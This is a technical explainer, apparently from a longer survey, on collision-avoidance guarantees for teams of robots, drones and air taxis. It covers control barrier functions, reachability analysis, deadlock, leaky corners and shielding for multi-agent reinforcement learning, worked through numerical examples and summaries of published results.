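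A drone can't change its velocity instantly, so its action is an acceleration, and the simple filter doesn't work. If h is the distance between the drones minus 0.5 m, dh/dt depends on their current velocities but not on the accelerations they are about to choose. The barrier condition therefore doesn't include the action. Either every action satisfies it or none does, so the filter can't separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

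The standard remedy, which Gadipudi and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Xiao and Belta, applies the condition twice. It defines

ψ = dh/dt + α₁h and requires dψ/dt + α₂ψ ≥ 0

The second derivative of h now appears, and it does depend on the accelerations. If ψ starts at 0 or above, it stays there by the earlier proof. Because ψ ≥ 0 is the barrier condition for h, h also stays at 0 or above.

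This works as long as the robots can accelerate as hard as the condition requires. Suppose two carts with the limits of Choi and colleagues' drones (a top speed of 1 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 0.5 m/s²) are 2 m apart on one track, approaching each other at top speed. With α₁ = α₂ = 2, h is 1.5 and ψ is 1, so both values are in the safe range. But the condition requires a combined braking of 2 m/s², or 1 m/s² per cart, which is twice what they can manage. Other gains wouldn't help, because each cart needs 1 m to stop and together they would use the whole gap. In such states, Gadipudi and colleagues let their filter break the condition at a penalty. The filter then always returns an action, but the proof no longer applies.

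A function h is a valid CBF only if some permitted action satisfies the barrier condition at every state where h is at least 0. Many natural choices fail this test. Ames and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep a distance D of at least 1.8 times its speed v from the car in front, with h = D − 1.8v. If the car is at this minimum distance and traveling at 22 m/s, and the one in front is traveling at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 12 m every second. To stop h from falling, the car has to brake at 12/1.8 = 6.7 m/s², about two-thirds of the acceleration of gravity. So h is a valid CBF if braking is unlimited, but not if the car can brake at no more than, say, 3 m/s².

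They solved this by building the available braking into h, so that the safe set contains only states from which the car can still keep its distance. Wang and colleagues did the same for pairs of robots. If two robots at distance d are closing at speed w, and their maximum accelerations are a₁ and a₂, they need a distance of w²/(2(a₁ + a₂)) to stop approaching each other. This must fit into the available margin, which leads to

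h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − 0.5)) − w

For the two carts, h = √3 − 2 = −0.27, which correctly places them outside the safe set. At a distance of 2 m, they may approach each other at no more than 1.73 m/s. Because this h depends on speed, its first derivative includes the accelerations, and the ordinary barrier condition is enough. Wang and colleagues use γh³ instead of αh, which allows a faster approach when h is large and a slower one when it is small.

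A robot with several neighbors may have no action that satisfies every pair's condition. Wang and colleagues planned for this case with a stricter h, which requires that both robots in a pair be able to brake to a standstill in time. A robot that has no such action then brakes as hard as it can. In a simulation with two robots, the filter intervened for 5.4 seconds with the stricter h and 4.5 seconds with the original.

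### Computing the safe set with reachability analysis

Stopping distances are easy to calculate because they assume one maneuver, but drones in open air can also swerve, unlike carts on a track. Suppose two drones are in the same situation, 2 m apart and approaching at 1 m/s each, and can accelerate at 0.5 m/s² along each axis. If both brake fully while also accelerating to their own right, they are closest after one second, at about 0.71 m. The 0.5 m rule allows this, so the state is safe, but Wang and colleagues' h excludes it. The drones lose this room to maneuver because of the choice of h.

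Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis takes every possible maneuver into account. For two cooperating agents, Choi and colleagues define the value function

V(x) = max over both agents' actions of [ min over t ≥ 0 of their distance at time t ]

V(x) is the smallest separation that will occur from state x if both agents steer as well as possible to avoid each other. The pair can stay safe exactly when V(x) is at least 0.5 m, so the states that meet this condition form the largest possible safe set.

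The other agent may not cooperate. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the general theory as a game in which one player steers away from danger and the other steers toward it. The second player may be another aircraft or a disturbance such as wind, and can respond instantly to the first player's current action. The worst-case value function is the smallest separation that occurs against this opponent.

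The difference can be large. Two carts approaching each other at top speed need an initial gap of 2.5 m if both brake, which covers 1 m of braking distance each plus the safety distance of 0.5 m. If one of them keeps coming at 1 m/s, the other has to brake and then reverse until it is retreating at the same speed. This takes four seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 4 m, so the initial gap has to be at least 4.5 m, 2 m more than when each cart can rely on the other to brake.

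To compute a value function, a program works backward in time. It starts with V(x) equal to the present separation ℓ(x) at every point of a grid of states and then repeats the update

V(x) ← min{ ℓ(x), max over u₁ of min over u₂ of V(x′) }

where u₁ is the agent's own action, u₂ is the opponent's, and x′ is the resulting state a short time later. For cooperating agents, both actions maximize. Each repetition looks one step further into the future, and the program stops when the values no longer change. In the limit of very short steps, the update becomes a partial differential equation named after Hamilton, Jacobi and Isaacs. Def-MARL's network for the worst future margin learns a similar quantity, but from sampled runs and without a proof.

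The grid makes this computationally demanding. Choi and colleagues describe a pair of air taxis with five numbers: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for the speed of each vehicle. With 40 grid points per dimension, that makes 40⁵, or about 100 million, states. They computed their value function within an hour on one graphics processor. A third vehicle adds four more numbers and multiplies the number of grid points by 40⁴, or 2.56 million. If the five-dimensional problem takes an hour and time grows in proportion to the number of grid points, the nine-dimensional one would take about 290 years.

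Bansal and colleagues describe ways around this for some systems, such as splitting a problem into smaller ones or, for linear dynamics, calculating values only at the states that matter. Faster hardware also helps. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs on a graphics processor in real time. But at 40 points per dimension, a processor a thousand times faster allows only one more dimension.

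### From a value function to a barrier function

A value function V identifies the safe states, but using it directly as a controller works poorly. The safest action never lets V decrease. If the agents' current separation is already the smallest that will occur, this action prevents them from getting any closer, even when they are far apart. Engineers therefore often let the agents act freely until V is close to the limit, then switch to the safest action. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, observe that this switching causes jerky motion and is sensitive to numerical errors in the gradient of V.

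Their alternative uses the value function as a barrier function. Let B = V − 0.5, so that B is at least 0 exactly on the largest safe set. Agents that steer as well as possible can always keep V from falling, so some permitted action has dB/dt ≥ 0. Inside the safe set, −αB is zero or negative, so the same action also satisfies dB/dt ≥ −αB. The filter therefore always has a solution for a single pair, even with limits on acceleration. The argument needs the gradient of V, which can fail to exist, though only at a negligible share of states.

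Choi and colleagues used this filter in the drone flights. They give a second version, based on the worst-case value function, for a neighbor that doesn't cooperate. It changes only the agent's own action and requires the barrier condition to hold for every action the neighbor could take.

The 2021 paper goes a step further and builds the gain into the value function. Leaving out disturbances, its control barrier-value function is

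B_α(x) = max over actions of [ min over t of e^(αt) h(x(t)) ]

where h is the present margin and t runs over a chosen time span. In other words, B_α is the largest number b for which the agents can keep the margin above b·e^(−αt) throughout. With α = 0 it is the ordinary value function. A larger α changes the values but not their sign, so the safe set remains the same.

Suppose the carts are 3 m apart and closing at 2 m/s. Full braking would use 2 m, so the smallest separation is 1 m and V − 0.5 is 0.5. With α = 1, a filter based on V − 0.5 immediately requires 75% of full braking. The margin is now 2.5 m, and under full braking it never drops below 2.5·e^(−t), so B₁ is 2.5. A filter based on B₁ therefore permits a closing speed of 2.5 m/s at this moment and does not intervene. Both filters have the same gain and protect the same safe set, but the one based on V − 0.5 intervenes earlier than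 it needs to.

### Predictive control

Model predictive control, the method behind the planners in the corridor flights, requires each of its short plans to satisfy the safety constraints. This alone doesn't guarantee safety, because a plan can end in a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Planners therefore usually require every plan to end in a state where the agent can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a free spot. If the planner later finds no better solution, the agent can complete its previous plan and stay there. With this requirement, predictive control needs no barrier function for the whole state space and can anticipate conflicts that a filter would react to only when they arise. But it has to solve a larger optimization problem at every step, and Choi and colleagues note that this often prevents real-time use in complex systems.

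### The assumptions behind each guarantee

All these guarantees require the run to start in the safe set and the model to match the real dynamics or differ from them by a bounded amount. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory of barrier functions to models that are slightly wrong.

A barrier filter also needs an accurate estimate of the state. If a robot's sensors overestimate the distance to its neighbor by 10 cm, the filter can let the two come within 40 cm of each other while it calculates a separation of 50 cm. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) adds a term to the barrier condition to protect against such errors, and an engineer can design this term without knowing how large the errors are.

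The theorem for barrier functions requires that at every moment some permitted action satisfies the condition, and that the controller's output changes smoothly enough with the state. Ames and colleagues prove this for their quadratic program when actions are unlimited, but state that it isn't guaranteed once limits are added.

Reachability analysis computes a set that is only as accurate as the grid, and its guarantee holds only for disturbances within the assumed bounds. If the calculation covers the next ten seconds, the guarantee does too. Predictive control needs a valid plan at the start and a safe final state for each plan. The optimizer must also finish in time, or the controller needs a stored plan to fall back on.

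The methods differ most in what they assume about other agents. The cooperative filter protects a pair only if both agents run it and know each other's proposed actions. Dividing the allowance between two robots removes the need to share proposed actions, but both robots still have to stay within their share. The worst-case filter assumes only that the neighbor can't exceed its physical limits, which makes its safe set smaller.

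## Why do controllers with safety guarantees slow down or get stuck?

A barrier filter can stop two robots that meet head-on, even though they could move aside and pass each other without breaking the 0.5 m rule. The delay can come from the gain, from assumptions about the other agents, from a filter that checks only the present action, or from resting points that the controller adds to the system.

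### Braking early or braking hard

Suppose two robots with a barrier filter approach each other at a combined speed w. The filter intervenes once their margin h has shrunk to w/α. From then on the closing speed is αh, which falls at a rate of α²h. The robots therefore brake hardest at the moment of intervention, with a combined deceleration of αw. Doubling α lets them start slowing down at half the margin, but requires twice the peak deceleration.

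Choi and colleagues' drones can each brake at 0.5 m/s². If two of them are closing at 2 m/s, α can be at most 0.5, and the filter intervenes at a margin of 4 m. Constant full braking would stop them within 2 m. The filter brakes fully only for an instant and then less and less, so it always needs twice the distance that constant full braking would. Barrier functions with the braking limits built in avoid much of this extra distance.

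*Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (Jankovic and Santillo, 2020) found a similar link between gain, braking and speed for teams of any size. It proves that agents can meet all pairwise constraints at once if each decelerates at λ times its speed, where λ is a rate that acts as the gain. The proof covers a drone that can brake at up to 0.5 m/s² only if its speed stays below 0.5/λ. That limit is 0.25 m/s at λ = 2, one of the two rates in the paper's simulations.

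In a group, the gain also changes how the other agents behave. In *Learning Adaptive Safety for Multi-Agent Systems*, Berducci, Yang and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot that used a barrier filter but had no information about the settings of the robots around it. It reached its goal with some gains but maneuvered too cautiously to succeed with others. The other robots reacted to its movements, sometimes opening a path and sometimes closing one. The best gain depended on the number of robots and how much distance the others kept.

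Their method, ASRL (adaptive safe reinforcement learning), trains a network to choose both the robot's action and the gain at every step. A changing gain doesn't weaken the barrier proof. If γₖ is the share of the margin that the robot may use up in step k, then

hₖ ≥ (1 − γ₀)(1 − γ₁)…(1 − γₖ₋₁) h₀

and the right-hand side can't be negative as long as every share lies between 0 and 1. The proof still requires a permitted action at every step.

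To isolate the effect of the gain, Berducci and colleagues kept a conventional controller and learned only the gain. They compared it with ten fixed gains and with a method that adjusts the gain to keep the filter's optimization problem solvable, using 100 test runs per setting. The fixed and adjusted gains performed about equally well, and the learned gain outperformed both. Apparently, keeping the problem solvable at each moment was not enough to make the filter cautious at the right times. However, ASRL's filter is allowed to break the barrier condition at a penalty, and it assumes that the other agents keep their current velocity. Training limits only the probability of a collision, so the learned gain performed better but without a hard guarantee.

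### Who is responsible for avoiding a collision?

Two robots that control their velocity are 1 m apart, with a safety distance of 0.5 m and α = 1. The filter lets them approach each other at a combined 0.5 m/s, so each may advance at 0.25 m/s if they cooperate. But a robot that assumes its neighbor will keep coming at 1 m/s has to retreat at 0.5 m/s. If both robots assume this, both retreat, and neither may advance until the margin beyond the safety distance is more than 1 m. They end up stuck 1.5 m apart, three times the required distance.

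The same problem arises on the road. *Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions* (Hegde and Bouroche, 2024) points out that an earlier barrier controller for a single car assumed other vehicles would make the worst possible decisions, which made it overcautious and held up traffic. In the paper's own design, connected cars decide one after another, from front to back. Each car shares its state and chosen action, and the cars behind treat that action as known. The car behind is therefore responsible for the gap, but it doesn't have to prepare for everything the car in front might do.

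For a lane change, they require

Δx/x_safe + Δy/y_safe ≥ 1

where Δx is the gap along the road and Δy the gap across it. The safe distance x_safe is the car's speed times a chosen headway, so at 20 m/s with a headway of 1.5 seconds it is 30 m. A car may drive right beside another if it keeps the full sideways distance y_safe. Once it has moved halfway in, it needs a gap of 15 m along the road. This lets a car start to change lanes before the whole 30 m is free.

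The design assumes two lanes, only connected cars, and communication without delays or losses. Hegde and Bouroche report no experiments, so the design's effect on traffic is unknown. For roads shared with human drivers, they propose larger distances and a return to the worst-case assumption.

Jankovic and Santillo did measure what different divisions of responsibility cost. They simulated five round agents, each 4 units wide, that had to cross a circular area 22 units wide. Every policy used the same barrier function and the same 100 sets of starting points and destinations:

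- Under the central policy, one program chooses all accelerations with full knowledge of what each agent wants to do.
- Under full responsibility, each agent avoids all the others by itself and treats their accelerations as zero.
- Under half responsibility, each agent of a pair contributes half of the required avoidance.
- Under the joint guess, each agent solves a program for the whole team, but sets the others' unknown preferred accelerations to zero.
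- The predictor-corrector policy starts from a similar guess, then compares the acceleration it calculated for each neighbor with the one it observes and corrects for the difference.

| Policy | Mean time (s) | Longest time (s) | Gridlocked runs | Runs in which some agent had no permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 12.98 | 22.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Full responsibility | 17.44 | 67.20 | 3 | 27 |
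| Half responsibility | 17.26 | 84.75 | 4 | 32 |
| Joint guess | 14.63 | 31.25 | 4 | 0 |
| Predictor-corrector | 12.76 | 23.75 | 0 | 0 |

The times exclude gridlocked runs, so they understate the delays under the three policies that gridlocked. Since all the policies used the same safety rule, the extra four seconds or so under full and half responsibility came from how these policies assign responsibility. The predictor-corrector policy was as fast as the central one without communication, although it requires good estimates of the neighbors' accelerations. It had no gridlock in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

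Full responsibility was also less safe than the central policy. Suppose the barrier condition allows two agents a combined acceleration of 1 m/s² toward each other, and each would otherwise accelerate at 0.8 m/s². Each agent assumes the other's acceleration is zero, so its own meets the condition, but together they reach 1.6 m/s². In one of Jankovic and Santillo's simulations, two agents collided this way while both were speeding up.

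Half responsibility prevents this as long as every agent can contribute its half. In another simulation, two agents tried to pass a stationary one from opposite directions. The stationary agent had no action that satisfied both constraints, and the other two collided with it because they relied on a contribution it couldn't make.

To prevent such collisions, Jankovic and Santillo increased each policy's safety distance according to its worst violation and repeated all the runs. This stopped the collisions under full responsibility, but gridlocked runs rose from 3 to 11. Under half responsibility, gridlocked runs rose from 4 to 5 and the mean time increased to 19.91 seconds. The central and predictor-corrector policies needed almost no extra distance and were as fast as before.

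### A filter that considers only the present action

A filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the barrier condition. For example, a robot might already be at the safety distance from another when its policy proposes driving straight at it at 1 m/s. Stopping changes the proposed velocity by 1 m/s, for a squared change of 1. Moving sideways at 0.5 m/s instead gives a squared change of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The filter therefore stops the robot, even though moving sideways would let it pass a moment later. The calculation is the same at the next step, so the robot stays stopped.

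Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove that this leads to deadlock when two robots start on the line between their goals and each has to get past the other. At first both drive freely. The filter then slows one of them, and later the other. It starts to slow a robot with speed v at the distance

d = 2v/α + √((2v/α)² + D²)

where D is the safety distance. At 1 m/s and with D = 0.5 m, this is 4.06 m for α = 1 and 1.21 m for α = 4. These distances differ from those in the earlier examples because the barrier function here is the squared distance minus D², and each robot takes half of the responsibility.

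Once the filter is slowing both robots, the barrier function shrinks exponentially, as in the earlier head-on example, and the robots almost stop near the safety distance. The proposed velocities and the filter's corrections all lie on the line between the robots, so neither moves sideways. The proof covers any combination of positive controller gains, so making one robot more aggressive doesn't help. Grover and colleagues prove a similar result for three robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and have to cross to the opposite side.

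The two-robot deadlock requires exact alignment, which is rare, and a small deviation is enough to break it. Suppose the robots are at the safety distance, their goals are far away, and the line between them is 1° off their direction of travel. The filter removes only the part of each velocity that points at the other robot. The small sideways part remains, and it grows as the robots start to slide around each other. At a proposed speed of 1 m/s, they are side by side after about 1.2 seconds. Ordinary sensor noise would usually be enough to start this sideways motion.

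### Resting points that hold the robot in place

Other deadlocks are stable, so the controller pushes the robot back to the point where it was stuck after a small disturbance. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show how this can happen with one robot and one round obstacle. Their controller uses a control Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the robot is from its goal. The controller must satisfy the barrier condition, but it may accept a penalty and reduce V more slowly than planned. The robot can then come to rest at the edge of the obstacle, at a point where the direction that reduces V fastest leads straight into the obstacle.

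In their example the goal is at the origin, the obstacle has radius 1.5 and is centered at (0, 3), and

V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²)

A robot that arrives from above can come to rest at the top of the obstacle, at (0, 4.5). If it moves a small distance s sideways along the edge, the first term adds 3s² to V. The edge also curves down toward the goal, which reduces V by about 1.5s². V increases overall, so the controller pushes the robot back to the top. It does the same anywhere on the edge within about 66° of the top. One simulated robot got stuck at the top after starting from (4, 4), well away from the obstacle.

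With equal weights on both directions, moving sideways adds only 0.5s² but saves 1.5s², so the robot slides off. The resting point is stable if V curves more strongly along the edge than the obstacle does, after scaling for the steepness of the two functions. A flat wall has no curvature, so it stops the robot even with equal weights.

In a team, each robot's neighbors act as obstacles. Grover and colleagues describe deadlock as a balance of forces, in which the pull toward the goal exactly cancels the push from neighbors at the safety distance. Every deadlocked robot has at least one neighbor at that distance, so deadlocks lie on the boundary of the safe set.

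The number of ways robots can block each other grows quickly with the size of the team. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) counts these patterns by which pairs block each other. N robots form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, each of which is either blocking or not, so there are at most 8 patterns for three robots, 1,024 for five and about 35 trillion for ten. Many of these patterns are geometrically impossible, but checking each one in advance is still impractical for a large team.

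### Ways out of deadlock and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add a small sideways push to the proposed action. This works well for the fragile two-robot deadlock, but Grover and colleagues warn that the robots may fall back into deadlock afterwards. Robots that push to different sides of the line between them can also block each other again. A rule such as "always pass on the right" prevents this, but Jankovic and Santillo note that the robots have to agree on it in advance or communicate. The rule also requires room to pass, which a doorway doesn't provide.

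Reis and colleagues instead change V, the measure of progress. Near an obstacle, their controller rotates V around the goal so that the fastest way to reduce it no longer leads straight into the obstacle. They prove that this removes all resting points on the boundary for a single robot, if the barrier function is convex and the robot can control every direction of its motion. The method requires a V with unequal weights, because rotating a round function changes nothing. If the robot also drifts, for example in a current, unwanted resting points can remain away from the boundary. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all possible resting points for a general class of systems and proposes another modified program. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025)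 adapts this kind of remedy to teams, with a weight that depends on each agent's measured risk.

At a doorway, one robot has to go first. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) achieves this by making the smallest change that gives the robots sufficiently different speeds. In its two-robot example, one robot has to be twice as fast as the other. If both are 3 m from the door and moving at 1 m/s, the smallest change is to 1.2 m/s and 0.6 m/s. The first robot then arrives after 2.5 seconds and the second after 5 seconds, instead of both after 3, but neither has to stop. If 1 m/s is already the top speed, the second robot has to slow to 0.5 m/s and arrives after 6 seconds.

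In *LiveNet* (2024), when the projected paths of two robots cross, the one that would reach the crossing point later yields. The controller intervenes only if the paths cross, which keeps unnecessary delays low. But the prediction assumes that the other robot will keep its heading and speed, so the order can be wrong if that robot turns or brakes. Arrival times also can't determine the order if both robots would arrive together, which is the symmetric case most likely to cause deadlock.

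Grover and colleagues developed a decentralized algorithm that gets robots out of deadlock, and proved that the robots reach their goals safely. They tested it in simulation with two and three robots and on small wheeled Khepera-IV robots. The evidence for this algorithm is stronger than it can be for a random push, but the tests involved far fewer robots than a warehouse or drone fleet would.

A planner that compares whole paths instead of single actions can prevent many deadlocks by making one robot wait or take another route. This takes more computation and usually more communication. Grover and colleagues describe a 2001 method by Jäger and Nebel that inserts waiting times to avoid collisions and, if the robots deadlock, has them plan new paths until they are free. Planning ahead doesn't help if the planner's objective is badly chosen, as it was for the central planner in the corridor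 flights.

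## Why do guarantees become harder to keep as agents are added?

A filter for two robots protects a single distance. With three robots, an action that protects one distance can shorten another. Suppose three robots that control their velocity directly are on a line, 1 m apart. The outer two drive toward the middle one at 1 m/s each and don't yield. The safety distance is 0.5 m and α is 1, so each gap has a margin of 0.5 m and may shrink by at most 0.5 m/s. The middle robot has to move right at 0.5 m/s or faster to keep the left gap from shrinking too quickly, and left at 0.5 m/s or faster to do the same for the right gap. It can satisfy either constraint alone, but the two conflict, so the filter's quadratic program has no solution.

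If the outer robots yield, the conflict disappears. When each slows to 0.5 m/s, the middle robot can stand still and both conditions hold.

If the outer robots don't yield, a violation is unavoidable on a track, because after half a second they are less than 1 m apart and the middle robot needs 0.5 m on each side. A larger gain only delays the conflict. In open space, the middle robot could escape by driving sideways at 0.58 m/s or faster, leaving the outer two to avoid each other. The filter rejects this escape because moving sideways doesn't immediately make the gaps shrink more slowly. The conflict in open space therefore comes from the filter, not from the safety requirement.

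### Leaky corners

Robots that can stop instantly can always stay safe if they all stop, since the distances between them then stay fixed. Vehicles with inertia may have no safe option, even if they all cooperate. For example, three carts might share a track and accelerate or brake at 0.5 m/s², like the drones of Choi and colleagues. The middle cart stands still while the outer carts approach it at 1 m/s, each from 1.4 m away.

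Any two of these carts could stay safe if the third were absent. If an outer cart brakes while the middle one accelerates away from it, they come no closer than 0.9 m. The outer carts need 1 m each to stop, which would leave them 0.8 m apart. That is enough for two carts, but with the middle cart between them, the outer carts must be at least 1 m apart to leave 0.5 m on each side of it. Some pair will therefore end up closer than 0.5 m, however well the three cooperate.

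A leaky corner is a state that is safe with respect to each neighbor separately but in which some violation is unavoidable. Filters that check one pair of agents at a time can't detect it.

Air taxis have even fewer ways to avoid a collision because they can't stop in flight. In Choi and colleagues' model, they fly at 30 m/s or faster and turn by at most 0.1 radians per second, so at the usual speed of 57 m/s the tightest turn has a radius of about 570 m. In one example, an aircraft starts at that speed with a second one 1.3 km away, flying diagonally toward the first one's path. The filter keeps these two safely apart. Choi and colleagues then add a third aircraft, 1.4 km from the first and flying in the opposite direction to it at 31 m/s. Every pair still starts inside its own safe set, and all three aircraft try to avoid each other, but they come closer than the safety distance.

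Choi and colleagues attribute this to a leaky corner. The simulation alone doesn't prove it, because it shows only that the pairwise filters failed, and some other joint maneuver might have worked. Settling the question would require computing a reachability value function for all three aircraft together, which would take about 290 years by the earlier estimate. Choi and colleagues say that finding leaky corners without such a computation remains an open problem.

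### At most one dangerous neighbor

Instead of locating the leaky corners, Choi and colleagues look for states that are certain to be free of them. Their Proposition 1 uses the two value functions introduced earlier: V for a pair that cooperates, and V_worst for an agent whose opponent does its worst. With r as the safety distance, the proposition has two conditions for an agent i:

- V(i, j) ≥ r for every neighbor j
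- V_worst(i, j) < r for at most one neighbor j

If both conditions hold, agent i and its neighbors can act so that agent i stays at least r away from every neighbor from then on.

In the proof, let n be the one neighbor that may break the worst-case condition. Since V(i, n) is at least r, agents i and n can avoid each other by cooperating. Every other neighbor satisfies the worst-case condition, so it can keep its distance from agent i whatever agent i does. Agent i can therefore choose its maneuver solely to avoid n. The three carts fail the second condition, because neither outer cart could stay 0.5 m away from the middle cart if the middle cart drove toward it.

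The paper's proof requires V_worst with the neighbor avoiding agent i, but its formula defines V_worst with agent i avoiding the neighbor. The two values can differ when one vehicle can escape more easily, for example because it is flying faster.

Checking both value functions for every pair takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues replace the worst-case condition with a conflict radius, the smallest distance beyond which V_worst is at least r for every combination of speeds and headings. An agent with at most one neighbor inside this radius satisfies the second condition. For identical vehicles, the mismatch in roles no longer matters, because the definition covers every combination of speeds and headings.

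Choi and colleagues list a conflict radius of 1 m for the drones and 1.4 km for air taxis that must stay 0.67 km apart. These values are too small for the definition. Two drones 1 m apart that approach each other at 1 m/s each will come within 0.5 m even if both do their best to avoid it. Against an opponent that keeps approaching at top speed, a drone needs 4.5 m, as in the earlier example with two carts. Swerving doesn't reduce this distance if the opponent copies every swerve. The analysis also requires agents to observe neighbors beyond the conflict radius, but the drones observe only those within 4 m.

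The listed distances are close to what two vehicles need to avoid colliding if they meet head-on at their usual speeds and both take evasive action. They can still discourage crowding during training, which is their purpose in the paper. But keeping all but one neighbor beyond these distances does not ensure that the conditions of Proposition 1 hold.

Even where the conditions hold, the result protects only agent i. Suppose aircraft A coordinates with B while C and D keep away from A. C and D may then turn into each other's paths, or C may turn into B's. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that removing it would require analyzing a combinatorial number of possible interactions.

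In flight, each agent's filter responds only to the neighbor with the smallest barrier value, the one that most urgently requires action. The filter therefore always has a single constraint to satisfy, but the pairwise guarantee applies only if both agents respond to each other. If A's most urgent neighbor is B, but B's is C, then A's safety depends on an evasive action that B may not take.

This approach worked well for drones in simulation. Choi and colleagues tested their own method with four and eight drones, in the same tests they used for DGPPO, and it had no near-collisions in 25 runs of each test. A more conventional barrier filter, which ignores limits on acceleration, also had none with four drones, but with eight the drones were too close in 8.8% of the recorded data. The eight-drone test also had a harder layout, so the increase isn't due to team size alone.

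The air taxis were harder to keep apart. When 16 of them flew through two crossing corridors, the full method still left some too close together in 0.056% of the recorded data.

### Dividing the joint constraint

*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) gives each pair of robots its own barrier condition and puts all these conditions, along with every robot's acceleration limits, into one quadratic program. For 20 robots in a plane, the program has 40 unknown acceleration components and 190 pair constraints.

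A computer can solve a program of this size quickly, but it needs every robot's state and proposed action at every step, and it has to return the corrected actions before the next step. If the robots solve the program separately, each one needs all this information. Dividing the joint constraint reduces the information each robot needs, but usually rules out some actions that the joint constraint would permit.

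One way is the division into fixed shares described earlier, which *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) applies to robots with uncertain positions. The robots don't have to communicate if they know the shares in advance; otherwise, they agree on them with their neighbors. If both robots in a pair keep to their shares, they meet the original condition, so the pair is still safe with the required probability.

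In the opening example, each gap may shrink at up to 0.5 m/s, and equal shares allow each robot to contribute 0.25 m/s. The outer robots slow to 0.25 m/s, and the middle robot may move at up to 0.25 m/s in either direction, so there is no conflict. More generally, a robot that controls its velocity can always meet its shares by standing still, however many neighbors it has. However, equal shares slow the outer robots, which could each advance at 0.5 m/s under the joint program while the middle one stood still.

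When agents have inertia, dividing a safety constraint between them can create conflicts, as it did in Jankovic and Santillo's simulations when each agent took half the responsibility. The paper on probabilistic certificates also warns that its divided constraints may have no solution in extreme cases. The robots then slow to a standstill, which can cause deadlock.

Another way to divide responsibility is to give agents priorities, as Hegde and Bouroche's design does for lane changes. Each agent needs only the decisions of those before it in the order, but the order has to leave every agent at least one safe action. This can fail, as in the opening example, where the outer robots act as if they had priority and the middle one has to adapt to both. If the middle robot had priority instead, both outer robots would slow down and none of the three would be stuck.

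A local filter uses even less information, covering only nearby agents or only the most urgent one. In the opening example, both neighbors are equally urgent. If the middle robot responds to the left one by moving right at 0.5 m/s, it and the right neighbor approach each other at 1.5 m/s and use up their margin in a third of a second. The right neighbor soon becomes more urgent, and the robot turns back. The filter always returns an action, but on a track it can't prevent a violation.

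### Centralized and factored shields

Shields face the same problem in discrete environments. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first shields for teams of learning agents. The safety rule is written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "two agents are never in the same cell." A program combines this rule with a rough model of the environment to form a game. At each step of the game, the environment presents a situation and the agents respond with a joint action. The program then finds all states from which the agents can obey the rule forever.

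A centralized shield allows only joint actions that keep the team within these states. If the team proposes any other joint action, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. For example, if one robot in a corridor stays in its cell and another tries to enter that cell, the shield makes the second robot stay where it is. The agents also receive a penalty for each correction, so they learn not to propose unsafe actions.

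Because the calculation covers all agents together, it excludes the leaky corners that pairwise filters miss. This gives the strongest guarantee of the designs compared here, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralized shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

Factored shields divide the space instead of the constraints. Each shield covers a region, such as a block of three by three cells, and whichever agents are in it. To cross a border, an agent requests to leave one shield and join the next. If either shield denies the request, the agent takes a default safe action, such as staying in its cell. Each shield is built to remain safe even if the neighboring shield does not admit a departing agent. Every agent is therefore safe at every step, as long as the model is correct and the default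 action is safe. An air taxi, which can't wait in place, would need a different default, such as circling in reserved airspace.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both designs with two agents on four maps, with ten training runs each. Without a shield, the agents still had an average of 0.2 to 0.9 collisions in the evaluation after training. With either shield they had none. The number of steps to the goals varied:

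| Map | Shortest possible | No shield | Centralized shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

The centralized shield shortened the trip on three of the four maps, probably because the agents no longer spent training on unsafe actions. On every map, agents took 4% to 17% more steps with factored shields than with the centralized one. Both kinds of shield enforce the same rule, so this difference comes from the division into regions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues mention the delay when agents switch shields as a possible cause.

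With four agents in a navigation task, only factored shields were feasible. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times when their paths crossed and about 14,400 times when they had to swap places with the agents opposite them. Shielded agents never collided, and they earned about the same reward as unshielded agents in the crossing task but less in the swapping task. Each factored shield can still handle only a limited number of agents, so shielding becomes infeasible again when too many gather in one region.

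*Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* describes shields that merge and split as agents move, so agents don't have to negotiate at fixed borders. But the merged shield of a large group still has to account for all its members together.

### Shields without communication

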